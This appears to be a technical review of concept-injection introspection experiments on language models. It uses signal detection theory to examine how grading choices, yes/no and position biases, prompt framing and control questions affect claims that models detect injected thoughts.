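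A simple regression on Gemma3-27B's concept vectors predicted 44% of the variation in detection rates for concepts it wasn't fitted on, so some vectors are consistently easier for this model to report. Gemma3-27B did best with vivid, concrete things, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns. These results come from slightly different measures, but a list of abstract nouns would probably favour Opus 4.1 in a direct comparison.

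The success rate of 20% for Opus 4.1 has the same ambiguity. The model might have a weak ability that succeeds about one time in five with any concept, or a reliable ability that works nearly every time but only with a fifth of the concepts. Either would produce about ten successes, so telling them apart requires repeated trials with each concept.

Repeating trials with the same concepts does little to reduce the uncertainty about other concepts. The gap between the two Gemma groups alone implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points across concepts. With that much variation, the average over a sample of 50 concepts has a 95% margin of about 8 points either way, even with unlimited trials per concept. With 500 concepts, the margin is about 2.5 points. Treating 50,000 trials on 500 concepts as 50,000 independent observations would give a margin of about 0.4 points, which is right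 for those 500 concepts but much too narrow for concepts in general.

### Incoherent answers

Strong injections can garble a model's reply, and studies differ in how they score such replies. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* leaves garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies out of its detection rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has its grader mark an incoherent reply as "no", which makes it a miss. Lindsey's rule also counts incoherent replies as failures.

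Suppose a model gives 30 coherent yeses, 30 coherent denials and 40 garbled replies on 100 injection trials. Its hit rate is 50% if the experimenter drops the garbled replies and 30% if they count as misses. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, d′ is 2.58 in the first case and 2.05 in the second. Dropping garbled replies changes the hit rate but hardly affects the false-alarm rate, because models rarely produce garbled text when nothing has been injected.

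Dropping the garbled replies gives the right hit rate only if the model would have detected those injections as often as the others. Otherwise, the estimate could be too low or too high. The injections that garble a reply are the strongest, which might make them the easiest to detect. But dropping them also removes the concepts that disrupt the model most, which changes the mix of concepts in the remaining trials. Counting garbled replies as misses gives a minimum for the hit rate, and counting them as hits gives a maximum. In the example these are 30% and 70%. Readers can work out both if a paper reports the share of garbled replies.

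The Qwen and Llama replication kept injection strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent at some layers, so a detection rate there could be based on only one reply in twenty. Its highest detection rates are less vulnerable to this problem, because Qwen's rate peaked at a fairly early layer, and its replies stayed mostly coherent at early and middle layers except at the highest strengths.

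Replies that a program cannot parse raise the same issue even when nothing is garbled. In Ferrara's experiments, some models failed to answer in the required format, and one lost two thirds of its intervention trials because it used up its word limit on reasoning. Ferrara dropped any pair of trials with an unreadable answer, which gave a pooled d′ of 0.004. Scoring unreadable answers as no evidence of detection instead gave −0.12. Neither value is evidence that the models detected anything, but the difference between them is about thirty times the first estimate.

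### Errors by the grader

Models usually answer in free text, so another model has to decide whether each reply is a yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used GPT-4.1-mini for this and lists possible grader bias among its limitations. The Qwen and Llama replication used Claude 3 Haiku.

Let a be the chance that the grader marks a denial as a yes, and b the chance that it marks a yes as a denial. If these chances are the same on both kinds of trial, the observed rates are

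H′ = (1 − b)H + a(1 − H) and F′ = (1 − b)F + a(1 − F)

When F is close to zero, even a small a can lower d′ considerably. For example, a model with H = 20% and F = 0.1% has a d′ of 2.25. If the grader misreads 1% of denials as yeses (a = 1%) and misses 10% of yeses (b = 10%), the observed hit rate falls only slightly, to 18.8%, but the observed false-alarm rate rises to 1.1%, and d′ drops to 1.41. Nearly all of that loss comes from the misread denials.

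Having no false alarms rules out much misreading of denials on no-injection trials. If the grader had misread 3% of plain denials as detections, 100 trials would probably have produced at least one apparent false alarm. But denials during an injection are often stranger, like the reply in which Opus 4.1 denied any injected thought and then said that the ocean was calm. A grader may misread those more often, which would raise the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate. If it misread 5% of denials on injection trials only, a model that never detected anything would appear to have a 5% hit rate and no false alarms.

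The grader's instructions also affect the criterion. Claude 3 Haiku's instructions had a separate category for uncertain replies such as "maybe", while GPT-4.1-mini's list "I think I detect an injected thought" as an acceptable yes. Counting more hedged replies as yeses raises the hit rate and, if the model also hedges on no-injection trials, the false-alarm rate, just as a more liberal criterion in the model would.

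The replication paper describes its grader as sometimes too permissive, but only in judging whether the model named the right concept, a task on which the grader was instructed to be very lenient. That leniency inflates identification rates but does not affect the yes-or-no rates. To measure errors in the yes-or-no rates, someone would have to grade a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which trials had an injection, and compare the grader's mistakes on trials with and without one.

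## A constant preference for yes or no

A model's preference for answering "yes" increases both hits and false alarms, and a preference for "no" reduces both. If the preference is equally strong with and without an injection, it changes the criterion but not d′.

The base version of Gemma3-27B is a clear example. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, it claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of no-injection trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4. These rates give a d′ between −0.07 and −0.02, which is effectively zero. The assistant version reported 38.2% of injections and had a false-alarm rate of 0%. Ranking the two by hit rate alone would put the base model slightly ahead, even though only the assistant detects injections.

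The base model has a 42% false-alarm rate, but its criterion is between 0.20 and 0.23, which is slightly conservative. When d′ is zero, the two distributions of evidence coincide, and an unbiased observer says yes half the time on both kinds of trial. The base model says yes a little less often than that. A stricter criterion would reduce its false alarms and its hits at the same rate.

The base model may simply be predicting how the transcript continues. According to the prompt, half the trials include an injection, so "yes" on somewhat under half of them is a reasonable prediction. If so, changing the stated rate should change how often the base model outputs "yes", while d′ stays at zero.

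### From base model to assistant

The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released a checkpoint after each stage of training, so researchers can see where detection appears. False-alarm rates were high in both the base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies. At a strength of 4, the SFT checkpoint's H − F was −11.5 percentage points. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to make the better of two replies to the same prompt more likely relative to the worse one. After DPO, the false-alarm rate was close to zero and H − F was +9.8 points.

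A negative H − F means that the model claims to detect a thought more often when there isn't one than when there is. A constant preference for either word can't cause this, because it pushes both rates in the same direction. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes the same point about models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Several of them scored below chance, which meant that features typical of human writing pushed their answers toward "AI". In the OLMo case, the injection may have pushed answers toward "no". Grading could also explain the negative value, because the grader marked incoherent replies as "no". If a model says yes in 45% of its coherent replies on both kinds of trial, and injections make a quarter of its replies incoherent, H falls to 34% while F stays at 45%, so H − F is −11 points.

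DPO clearly made the criterion stricter. Whether it also raised sensitivity depends on how the evidence is distributed. If the evidence varies equally on injection and control trials, no change of criterion can turn a negative H − F into a positive one, so sensitivity must have risen. But if it varies more on injection trials, the same evidence can give H < F under a lax criterion and H > F under a strict one. This could explain the OLMo results only if the difference in spread were large. With false-alarm rates of 45% before DPO and 0.5% after, for example, the evidence would have to vary nearly three times as much on injection trials.

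Evidence from inside Gemma3-27B also favours a real change in sensitivity. In the assistant version, one feature that promotes "no" is most active without an injection and becomes less active as injections get stronger. This pattern is much weaker in the base model.

To find out which part of DPO matters, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways.

| Training applied to the SFT checkpoint | H − F, in points |
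|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two replies | +14.3 |
| SFT on the better replies only | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 |
| SFT on the worse replies only | −16.2 |
| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with better and worse swapped | −21.8 |

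Only the methods that contrast a better reply with a worse one, and label them correctly, produced a difference clearly above zero. Random labels gave +0.6 points, well within the margin of error, and training on good replies alone wasn't enough either. The subject of the pairs mattered less. Training on any single domain, such as code or science, gave between +3.8 and +14.9 points, and leaving out any one domain still gave at least +8.3. Safety data alone gave the smallest gain, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on examples of refusing requests.

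These results are differences between rates, and the same difference can correspond to very different sensitivities. A difference of 14 points gives a d′ of about 1.5 if the rates are 14.5% and 0.5%, but only 0.35 if they are 57% and 43%. The recipe also worked poorly on Gemma. Applying DPO to the base model produced a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's own assistant version, so most of the assistant version's ability must come from something else in its post-training.

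Lindsey found a similar pattern in Claude. Base models had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none had a net score above zero. This is weaker evidence than the Gemma result because a success also requires the model to identify the right concept. A base model could therefore say yes more often under injection and still score below zero.

Strict scoring also makes a positive result more convincing. Some of the "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic post-trained to avoid refusals, had high false-alarm rates, and the helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant" in its false alarms. But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had significantly more correct identifications than false alarms. A model that said yes at random would rarely name the right word, so these three must have had some information about the injection, even though they said yes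 readily.

### Prompts that might move the criterion

Changing the prompt can move the criterion with less compute than retraining. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared seven prompts on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B.

| Prompt | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Says that half the trials include an injection | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
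| Skeptical | Claims that 20% of trials include an injection and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Structured | Requires the form "Detection: Yes/No" | Less detection in Gemma, but not in Qwen |
| Unprompted | Asks only whether the model notices anything unusual | Fewer hits, more false alarms |
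| Hints | Describes injected thoughts as strong associations | Fewer hits, more false alarms |

A looser criterion should raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The last two prompts raised the false-alarm rate but lowered the hit rate, so they reduced sensitivity, whatever they did to the criterion. The structured prompt's effect on Gemma is ambiguous because fewer hits could come from a stricter criterion or from lower sensitivity. A stricter criterion would normally lower the false-alarm rate too, but that rate was already zero.

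The framing of the dialogue also affected the model's answers. Gemma3-27B detected fewer injections when the researchers removed the speaker labels or swapped the user and assistant roles, but it still raised no false alarms. When the prompt was a story about an AI reporting its internal state, or about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, the model reported injected thoughts when there were none. Perhaps it was predicting what a character in such a story would say. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* also found that detection in its Qwen and Llama models was highly sensitive to the prompt.

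Lowering the injection rate from a half to a fifth, as the skeptical prompt does, raises an ideal observer's criterion from 0 to 1.39/d′. If Gemma's true false-alarm rate under the original prompt is 0.5%, its d′ is 2.28 and its criterion is 1.44. An ideal observer with that sensitivity would use a criterion of 0.61 under the skeptical prompt, so Gemma is already much stricter under the original prompt than the skeptical prompt would justify. Gemma's criterion would be ideal if injections occurred on about 4% of trials, or if a false alarm were 26 times as bad as a miss.

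If Gemma moved its criterion by the ideal amount, from 1.44 to 2.05, its hit rate would fall from 38% to 18%. The false-alarm rate would hardly change, so a response to the stated rate would show only in the hit rate. The skeptical prompt also includes an instruction to be cautious, so a drop in the hit rate could come from either that instruction or the stated rate.

A cleaner test would raise the stated rate and change nothing else. At a stated rate of 90%, a shift of the ideal size would give Gemma a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. False alarms would then be common enough to measure, so the experimenter could check whether d′ had stayed the same.

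Laubrock ran this kind of test on the authorship task by telling models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Changing the stated rate moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons and left sensitivity roughly unchanged, as the theory predicts. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by exactly the change in the stated log-odds. Base models shifted theirs by less, and most post-trained models by more. If injection judgments follow the same pattern, post-trained models should overreact to a stated injection rate, so the "50%" in the standard prompt would affect their answers.

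### A strict threshold or a liking for "no"

A positive criterion can mean that the model reports an injection only when the evidence is strong, or that it tends to answer "no" whatever the question. One way to tell these apart is to reverse the question so that "no" reports an injection. A model with a strict threshold will then answer "yes" more often, while a model biased toward "no" will keep answering "no".

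Dong and colleagues did this with 16 models and a set of questions about using tools. A typical question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. Each question has an evidence score from −3 to +3 for how much the tool would help, and the criterion is the score at which the model favours acting half the time. The reversed versions ask, for example, whether using the tool is a mistake, so "no" means that the person should use it. If t is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "no", then

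criterion on the direct question = t + b

criterion on the reversed question = t − b

The average of the two criteria gives t, and half their difference gives b.

All 16 models were conservative on the direct question, but for different reasons. GLM-4-32B had a criterion of +2.56, the sum of a threshold of −0.86 and a preference for "no" of +3.42. Without that preference, it would have been slightly too willing to use tools. Three Qwen3.5 models had a similar preference and mostly said no whether the question asked if using the tool was wise or if it was a mistake. The other 12 models stayed conservative even after the correction for any preference for yes or no. Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B and three Gemma models said yes to 19–36% of the direct questions and 75–90% of the reversed ones, so their answers depended on what the question asked.

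Gemma3-27B, one of those Gemma models, had a criterion of +2.45, which split into a threshold of about +3.4 and a word preference of −0.97, mildly favoring "yes". This is some evidence that its denials in injection experiments don't come from a preference for the word "no". The evidence is weak because a model's criterion on the tool questions often failed to predict its criterion on other benchmarks.

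Rewording the question without reversing its direction would not have revealed the preference. Dong and colleagues also tried five paraphrases of this kind, including one that asked whether the tool was appropriate, and at least 15 of the 16 models stayed conservative on each. In all seven injection prompts, "yes" also counts as reporting an injection, so stable results across them can't rule out a preference for "no".

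### Biases toward words and positions

A preference for "no" differs from people's tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for this tendency to agree in five models by asking about legal texts in several ways. For example, Braun asked neutrally whether a clause was valid or void, and in another version asked, "Is this clause valid?" In English, the yes-or-no version increased the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and concluded that in English the models lean toward "no" regardless of what the word means in context.

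The published counts don't support the last part of that conclusion. When the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a "no" means "valid". Braun compared the number of noes with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question, but the correct baseline is the number of "valid" answers. Against that baseline, all five models said no less often than consistency required. Llama-3.3-70B said yes to 1,289 of the 3,394 "agree" questions and 3,125 of the "disagree" questions, so it must have said yes to both versions of at least 1,020. The models' answers seem closer to a strict threshold for accepting the statement than to a preference for "no".

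Models also favour options based on their position. In Laubrock's study, the OLMo 2 base model called 89% of short chat messages AI-written when the options came in one order and none when the order was reversed. An experimenter who always printed "yes" and "no" in the same order could mistake this position bias for a preference between the words.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 1.35 million trials with moral dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off had a total bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 was a pull toward "no" and −0.21 was a pull toward whichever option came last. The two Gemini models favoured the first option. Reasoning changed the mix of biases but didn't reliably remove them, although every component was small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum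 reasoning.

A third bias is toward affirming whatever the question proposes. In a yes-or-no question, "yes" is always the affirmative answer, so a bias against the word "yes" can hide this one. When Huang reversed yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning showed almost no bias, but when the answers were labelled A and B, it showed a bias of +0.42 toward affirmation. Reversing a yes-or-no question measures the sum of the two biases, which is enough to correct yes-or-no answers, but the correction may not work for another answer format.

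Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had a second model transcribe them. Transcribers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and the resulting judgments matched ratings collected without a yes-or-no format. Most injection experiments already use free text and a grader, which should reduce the effect of printed options but doesn't remove the effect of asking the model whether it detects something.

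### Reversing the injection question

The equivalent test for concept injection is to ask, "Was this a control trial, with nothing injected?" and count "no" as a report of detection. Suppose two models both report 30% of injections on the direct question, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, so both have a d′ of 1.53 and a criterion of 1.29. One has a strict threshold and no preference between the words, while the other has a preference of 0.8 for "no".

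| Model | Question | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Direct | 30% | 2% | 1.29 |
| Strict threshold only | Reversed | 30% | 2% | 1.29 |
| Preference for "no" | Reversed | 86% | 33% | −0.31 |

For the model that prefers "no", averaging the two criteria gives an evidence threshold of 0.49. The preference for "no" accounts for about three fifths of the model's apparent caution.

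The method assumes that the model interprets both questions equally well. The experimenter can check this by comparing d′ between them, since a lower d′ on the reversed question would suggest that the model sometimes misinterpreted it. This is a risk especially for base models. Laubrock found that several did poorly at judging whether negated statements were true, although their activations contained the information.

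The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* asked 14 open-weight models, "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and measured how injecting vectors for 50 concepts changed the yes–no logit difference. A model that detects injections should move toward "no". For comparison, the experiment injected the same vectors during factual questions with the answer yes, such as "Is the Earth round?"

The results varied widely across models. Injections pushed Mistral-123B toward "no" on the control-trial question and toward "yes" on the factual ones, which is consistent with detection. Qwen-235B moved toward "no" on both, so its apparent detection could be a general effect of the injection. Qwen-14B moved strongly toward "yes" on the control-trial question, becoming more confident that nothing had been injected when something had. The author suspects that some models misunderstood the question.

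Subtracting the no-injection baseline removes any constant preference for a word from this experiment's results, but that preference can be measured from the baselines themselves. On no-injection trials, a model's evidence and threshold push the direct and reversed answers in opposite directions, while a preference for a word pushes both the same way. If the model understands both questions, the average of its two baseline logit differences measures its preference for "yes", and a negative average means it prefers "no".

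## When the injection itself pushes answers toward yes

An injection can push a model toward "yes" on any question, including questions unrelated to injected thoughts. Unlike a constant preference for "yes", this shift occurs only on injection trials, so it raises the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate, and the resulting increase in d′ is mistaken for sensitivity.

Suppose a model cannot detect injections, but any injection raises its yes–no logit difference by 3, whatever the question. When the experimenter asks the model whether it detects a thought, the difference is −4 without an injection and −1 with one. The model therefore says yes on 1.8% of no-injection trials and 26.9% of injection trials, which gives a d′ of 1.48.

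A control question can reveal the shift. The experimenter injects the same vectors but asks a question whose correct answer is always no, such as "Is the Earth flat?" If the logit difference for this question is also −4 without an injection, the model will say yes on 26.9% of injection trials, and those answers don't count as detections.

### The same problem in perception research

Psychologists face the reverse of this problem. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, small fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. If every line in a test has the lengthening fins, people call both the long and the short lines "long" more often. Hits and false alarms rise together, so the analysis shows a change of criterion, even though the lines look longer to people.

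*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) argues that a perceptual effect can change measured bias without changing d′, although many researchers assume that an effect on bias alone must come from the decision. The measures d′ and c describe only how the answers fall across two kinds of trial, so which of them changes depends on which trials the manipulation affects. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the fins are on every line, so a change in perception looks like bias. Concept injection adds the vector to only half the trials, so a bias toward yes can look like a change in perception.

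Perception researchers separate perceptual bias from decision bias by adding a second measurement. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, people either classified lines as shorter or longer than a reference or reproduced their length. The illusion changed both kinds of response, but changing the rewards or how often each kind of line appeared changed only the classifications. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* describes another solution, comparing two conditions, which separates the biases only if the researcher knows how the biases in the two conditions are related. A control question provides such a second condition, and researchers usually assume that the injection pushes answers to both questions toward yes equally.

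### Equal shifts in small models

In the blog post *Introspection or confusion?*, Victor Godet applied this control to small open-weight models, the largest of which was a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters. Godet added the "all caps" vector at the last token of the prompt, asked "Do you detect an injected thought?", and told the model to answer only yes or no. The control question was whether the model believed that 1+1=3.

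As the injection got stronger, the yes–no logit difference rose in much the same way on both questions, until the model answered yes to both. Varying the layer at a fixed strength also produced the same pattern on both questions. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved similarly, including some with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

At an injection strength of about 6, the Mistral model answered "yes" to the detection question and "no" to 1+1=3. An experimenter who recorded only the answers at that strength would have reported successful detection and a clean control. But the logit differences for both questions were moving toward "yes", and only the one for the detection question had crossed zero.

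Godet attributes the effect to confusion. The logit difference averages around zero over many questions, so a disturbance that overwhelms the question moves a firm "no" toward zero. If so, a firm "yes" should also move toward zero, whereas a true shift toward "yes" would make it firmer. Both explanations predict that a firm "no" will weaken, so control questions with a firm "no" can't distinguish them.

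Godet's main test used one vector and one control question, and its prompt did not explain what an injection was. A commenter on the post repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models, using vectors for single words and Lindsey's prompt. The answers to the two questions shifted together for some words but diverged for others. For example, with "logic" injected at strength 2, the 27-billion-parameter model shifted toward "yes" on the detection question, while its tendency to answer "yes" to the control question stayed below baseline. These are selected examples, but they suggest that an average across concepts could hide a few that the model does detect.

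*Detecting the Disturbance* ran a larger version on Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters added the vector only on the tokens of one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. To remove the model's strong preference for "no", they counted any rise in the logit difference above its no-injection baseline as a detection. This adjusted accuracy was 97.3% for injections at layer 0 with a strength of 5.

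They then injected the same vectors during factual questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the setting that gave 97.3%, the injection raised the logit difference by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions. The two increases were also similar at every depth, as these averages over the five strengths show.

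| Injection layer | Shift on the detection question | Shift on the control questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the detection question and on the control questions had a correlation of 0.999. The correlation would be just as high if the detection question always shifted twice as far as the controls, so the average difference between the shifts is stronger evidence that they were about the same size. That difference was −0.01 logits, give or take 0.03.

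From layer 8 onward, the injections pushed answers to both kinds of question slightly toward "no". Neither a yes-shift nor the confusion Godet describes would produce this for a detection question with a baseline of −3.96. A push toward "no" would make a raw hit rate understate detection, so researchers need the control even when they don't suspect a bias toward "yes".

The 97.3% is also not the rate at which the model says yes. An average shift of 3.19 leaves the logit difference at −0.77, so the model's most likely answer is still "no". At temperature 1, it would say yes on about 32% of injection trials and 1.9% of the others. Those rates give a d′ of 1.60, but all of it comes from a shift that also makes the model more likely to say that humans can breathe underwater. The model did have some information about the injections, because it identified which of ten sentences contained one far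 more often than chance, but its yes-or-no answers did not reflect that information.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, by three of the same researchers, interprets this result in two opposite ways. The main text presents the 0.999 correlation and an average difference of −0.006 ± 0.033 logits as proof that the yes-or-no test is confounded in small models. Appendix B describes a different experiment, with the 1+1=3 question, other layers and strengths of up to 250. It reports the same two figures, but gives −0.006 ± 0.033 as the shift on the control question alone, and concludes that the model's yes answers show "genuine sensitivity" to the injection.

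The appendix probably repeats the main experiment's numbers under the wrong label, since two different experiments would be unlikely to agree to the third decimal place. The main text's reading is right, because its plot shows that answers to the control question shifted exactly as much as answers to the detection question at every point. A shift on the detection question alone would have supported detection.

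### Why a firm "no" can hide a shift

Lindsey had already run a control of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the concept vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer was no, half about facts and half about the model itself. The injections did not increase the rate of yes answers. Very strong injections made the replies incoherent, but strength 2, which the main analyses used, did not.

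However, Lindsey counted answers, and a large shift toward "yes" can leave the count unchanged if the model starts out confident enough in "no". The table shows how the same shift of +4 affects answers to questions with different baselines.

| Yes–no logit difference before | Yes rate before | Yes rate after a shift of +4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 50% |
| −8 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
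| −12 | 0.0006% | 0.03% |

Adding 4 to the log-odds of yes takes a question at −4 from an occasional yes to an even split. The same shift takes a question at −12 only to −8, where the experimenter would need about 3,000 trials to expect a single yes. A model may have some doubt about the answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" but almost none about "Is Australia larger than Asia?" An injection that causes this shift could therefore produce many apparent detections and no yes answers to the control question.

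How much this weakens Lindsey's control depends on how large the shift would have to be. Opus 4.1 had a hit rate of at least 20% and a false-alarm rate of at most about 3%. If we treat all concepts alike, the injections must have raised the logit difference on the detection question by at least 2.1. If the true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, the rise was at least 5.5.

Suppose a general yes-shift caused the whole effect. A shift of 2.1 would raise the yes rate on a control question with a baseline of −8 to only 0.3%, which probably wouldn't show up in 50 trials. A shift of 5.5 would raise it to 7.6%, which probably would show up, but a question with a baseline of −12 would still be at 0.15%. Lindsey's control therefore rules out a general yes-shift only if some of the 20 questions had baselines not far below the detection question's. The published answer rates don't settle this, but the logits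 would. Until someone compares them, the claim in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that large Claude models are free of the problem goes beyond the evidence.

### Injection strength and four kinds of control question

Theia Vogel, who had found signs of detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, defended this kind of experiment in an online exchange with Godet. Vogel mainly argued that noise depends on injection strength and that strengths are not comparable between models. A strength of 20 may be extreme for Mistral, but it did not affect the answers to control questions in Vogel's model. That model said yes half the time when asked about an injection only after Vogel raised the strength to 500, and by then it was also saying yes to the control questions half the time.

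Real detection would produce a range of strengths at which only the detection question flips, but Godet's Mistral model also had such a range, at around strength 6, with no sign of detection in the logits. Vogel's comparison is more convincing where it uses logits. In one version, the prompt gave the wrong location for the injection. This raised the yes rate without an injection from 0.8% to 3%, but the injection shifted the logit difference only half as far. If noise had a larger effect on less certain answers, the shift should have been larger. Still, confusion could account for part of the reduction, because if injections pull every logit difference toward zero by the same proportion, they should move the less firm "no" about 72% as far.

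Vogel's experiments also differed in timing. The full study, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), added the vector only while the model processed an opening exchange and removed it before asking the question. A model stores intermediate results for text it has processed and reuses them later, so the injection could still affect the answer, but it no longer acted directly on the tokens that produced the answer.

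The study sorted its control questions into four classes by how the model answers them without an injection. The prompt for the detection question in the table's last row explained how a model might have access to its earlier states.

| Questions | Example | Yes rate without injection | Largest change under injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 always-no | Are you a human? | About 0% | Under 0.2 points |
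| 8 always-yes | Is the Earth a planet? | About 100% | Under 0.2 points |
| 6 varied | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | About 50% | 8.0 points |
| 4 confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | 25.8 points |
| Detection question | Do you detect an injected thought? | 0.8% | 39.1 points |

The always-no questions alone would be weak evidence against a general shift toward yes. The yes rate on the detection question rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4 logits. The same shift on an always-no question with a baseline below −10.6 logits would raise its yes rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Always-yes questions cannot reveal a shift toward yes because their yes rate is already at the ceiling.

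The varied questions are a much better test. A shift of 4.4 logits would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to nearly 99%, but these questions moved by at most 8 points. Averaging over six questions could hide some movement in opposite directions, but an equal push toward "yes" on every question would have been obvious.

Questions near 50% cannot reveal confusion, because confusion pulls the logit difference toward zero and theirs is already there. The always-no and always-yes questions are more useful because they start far from zero. If confusion alone moved the detection question from −4.8 to −0.4, the injection must have removed about 91% of the model's confidence. The same loss would move a question from −12 to about −1 and raise its yes rate from almost zero to 26%. No class of always-no questions averaged close to that. Together, the four classes rule out both simple explanations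 for this model and prompt.

They do not rule out an effect confined to questions the model finds difficult. The correct answer to every confusing question is "no", but common misconceptions make the model's answers unreliable. Under several prompts, injection shifted the answers to these questions more than it shifted the answers to the detection question. Under those prompts, a "yes" to the detection question is not evidence of detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that injection may cause a diffuse disturbance that happens to affect answers about introspection more than factual ones.

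Lindsey used all 20 of these questions, the 16 always-no ones and the four confusing ones. If only the confusing ones had risen by 25.8 points in Lindsey's experiment, the average over all 20 would have risen by about 5 points. Opus 4.1 may well be more certain than a small Qwen model that snakes have no eyelids, so its results could be quite different. But averaging over mostly obvious questions dilutes any shift in the few sensitive ones, so results for individual questions are more useful.

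In another experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built a vector from the difference between the ordinary model and a version that further training had made behave badly. Averaged over prompts, injecting it raised the yes rate by 2.0 points on the introspection questions and by 16.6 points on the varied control questions. Because the rise was larger on the control questions, the researchers did not count the result as detection.

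### Questions closer to the detection question

Unlike "Do you detect an injected thought?", a factual question does not mention experiments or ask the model about itself, and it does not follow a user's announcement that something will happen on half the trials. A push toward "yes" that depends on any of these features would not affect answers to the factual question.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* started with Lindsey's 20 questions and tested them on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. For each model, the experimenters injected the ten concepts it detected most often, at 15 layers and five strengths, for 750 trials per question. Among the questions Qwen answered correctly without an injection, the rate of yes answers rose substantially only for "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to 22.7%. Qwen's usual wrong guess about injected thoughts is "apple", so the rise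 may reflect a bias toward fruit more than a bias toward yes. For Llama, the only such rise was on "Do snakes have eyelids?", to 11.2%.

Answers to some other questions moved away from yes. Without an injection, Qwen wrongly said yes when asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether a household fire could destroy diamonds. Under injection, it said yes to these on 54.0% and 51.5% of trials. This looks more like confusion than a push toward "yes", but the experimenters asked each question only once without an injection, so Qwen may have been almost as likely to say no then too.

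The paper also partly addresses the problem of firm noes by measuring the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at each layer during the control questions. A general shift toward "yes" should have raised this ratio even where the final answer was a firm "no", but at most layers injection left it at or below its baseline.

The results changed when the experimenters kept the form of the injection prompt and replaced only its subject. In one version, the user claims they can give the model hands it can feel, says this will happen on 50% of trials, and asks, "Do you have hands you can feel right now?" With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. In another version, the user asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection, but said yes in 16.3% of its coherent replies with one at the same layer and strength.

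These rates are far higher than those for nearly all the plain questions, so a large part of the push toward "yes" depends on the form of the prompt. The question about detecting a thought still got a "yes" roughly 30–60% of the time at these layers, more often than any of the absurd questions. The paper takes the remaining gap as evidence of introspection.

The gap may also arise because the model finds the claim about an injected thought more plausible than the claim about having hands. A researcher can inject a thought into a language model but can't give it hands. If the model finds the first claim more plausible, its baseline logit difference on that question will be closer to zero, and the same push will produce more yeses. Without an injection, the yes rate was 0% on both questions, so the experiment can't show how far either baseline was from zero.

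The sign of the corrected result depends on baseline yes rates that nobody measured precisely. With an injection, the yes rate was 53.9% for the detection question at layer 30 and 29% for the hands question. If the true rates without an injection were 0.1% for detection and 1% for hands, the injection moved the detection question by 7.1 logits and the hands question by 3.7, which strongly favours detection. If the baselines were the other way round, the shifts were 4.8 and 6.0, and the hands question moved further. Both cases are compatible with seeing no yes answers in a few dozen trials without an injection. These figures are rough because the 53.9% is an average over injection strengths.

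In the closest control, Qwen read a transcript in which a researcher asked a different model whether it detected a thought, and had to judge whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. But while the experimenters were injecting vectors into Qwen, it often said that the other model had an injected thought. For injections at many layers, it said this as often as it reported an injected thought in itself, though at some early layers it reported far more injections in itself.

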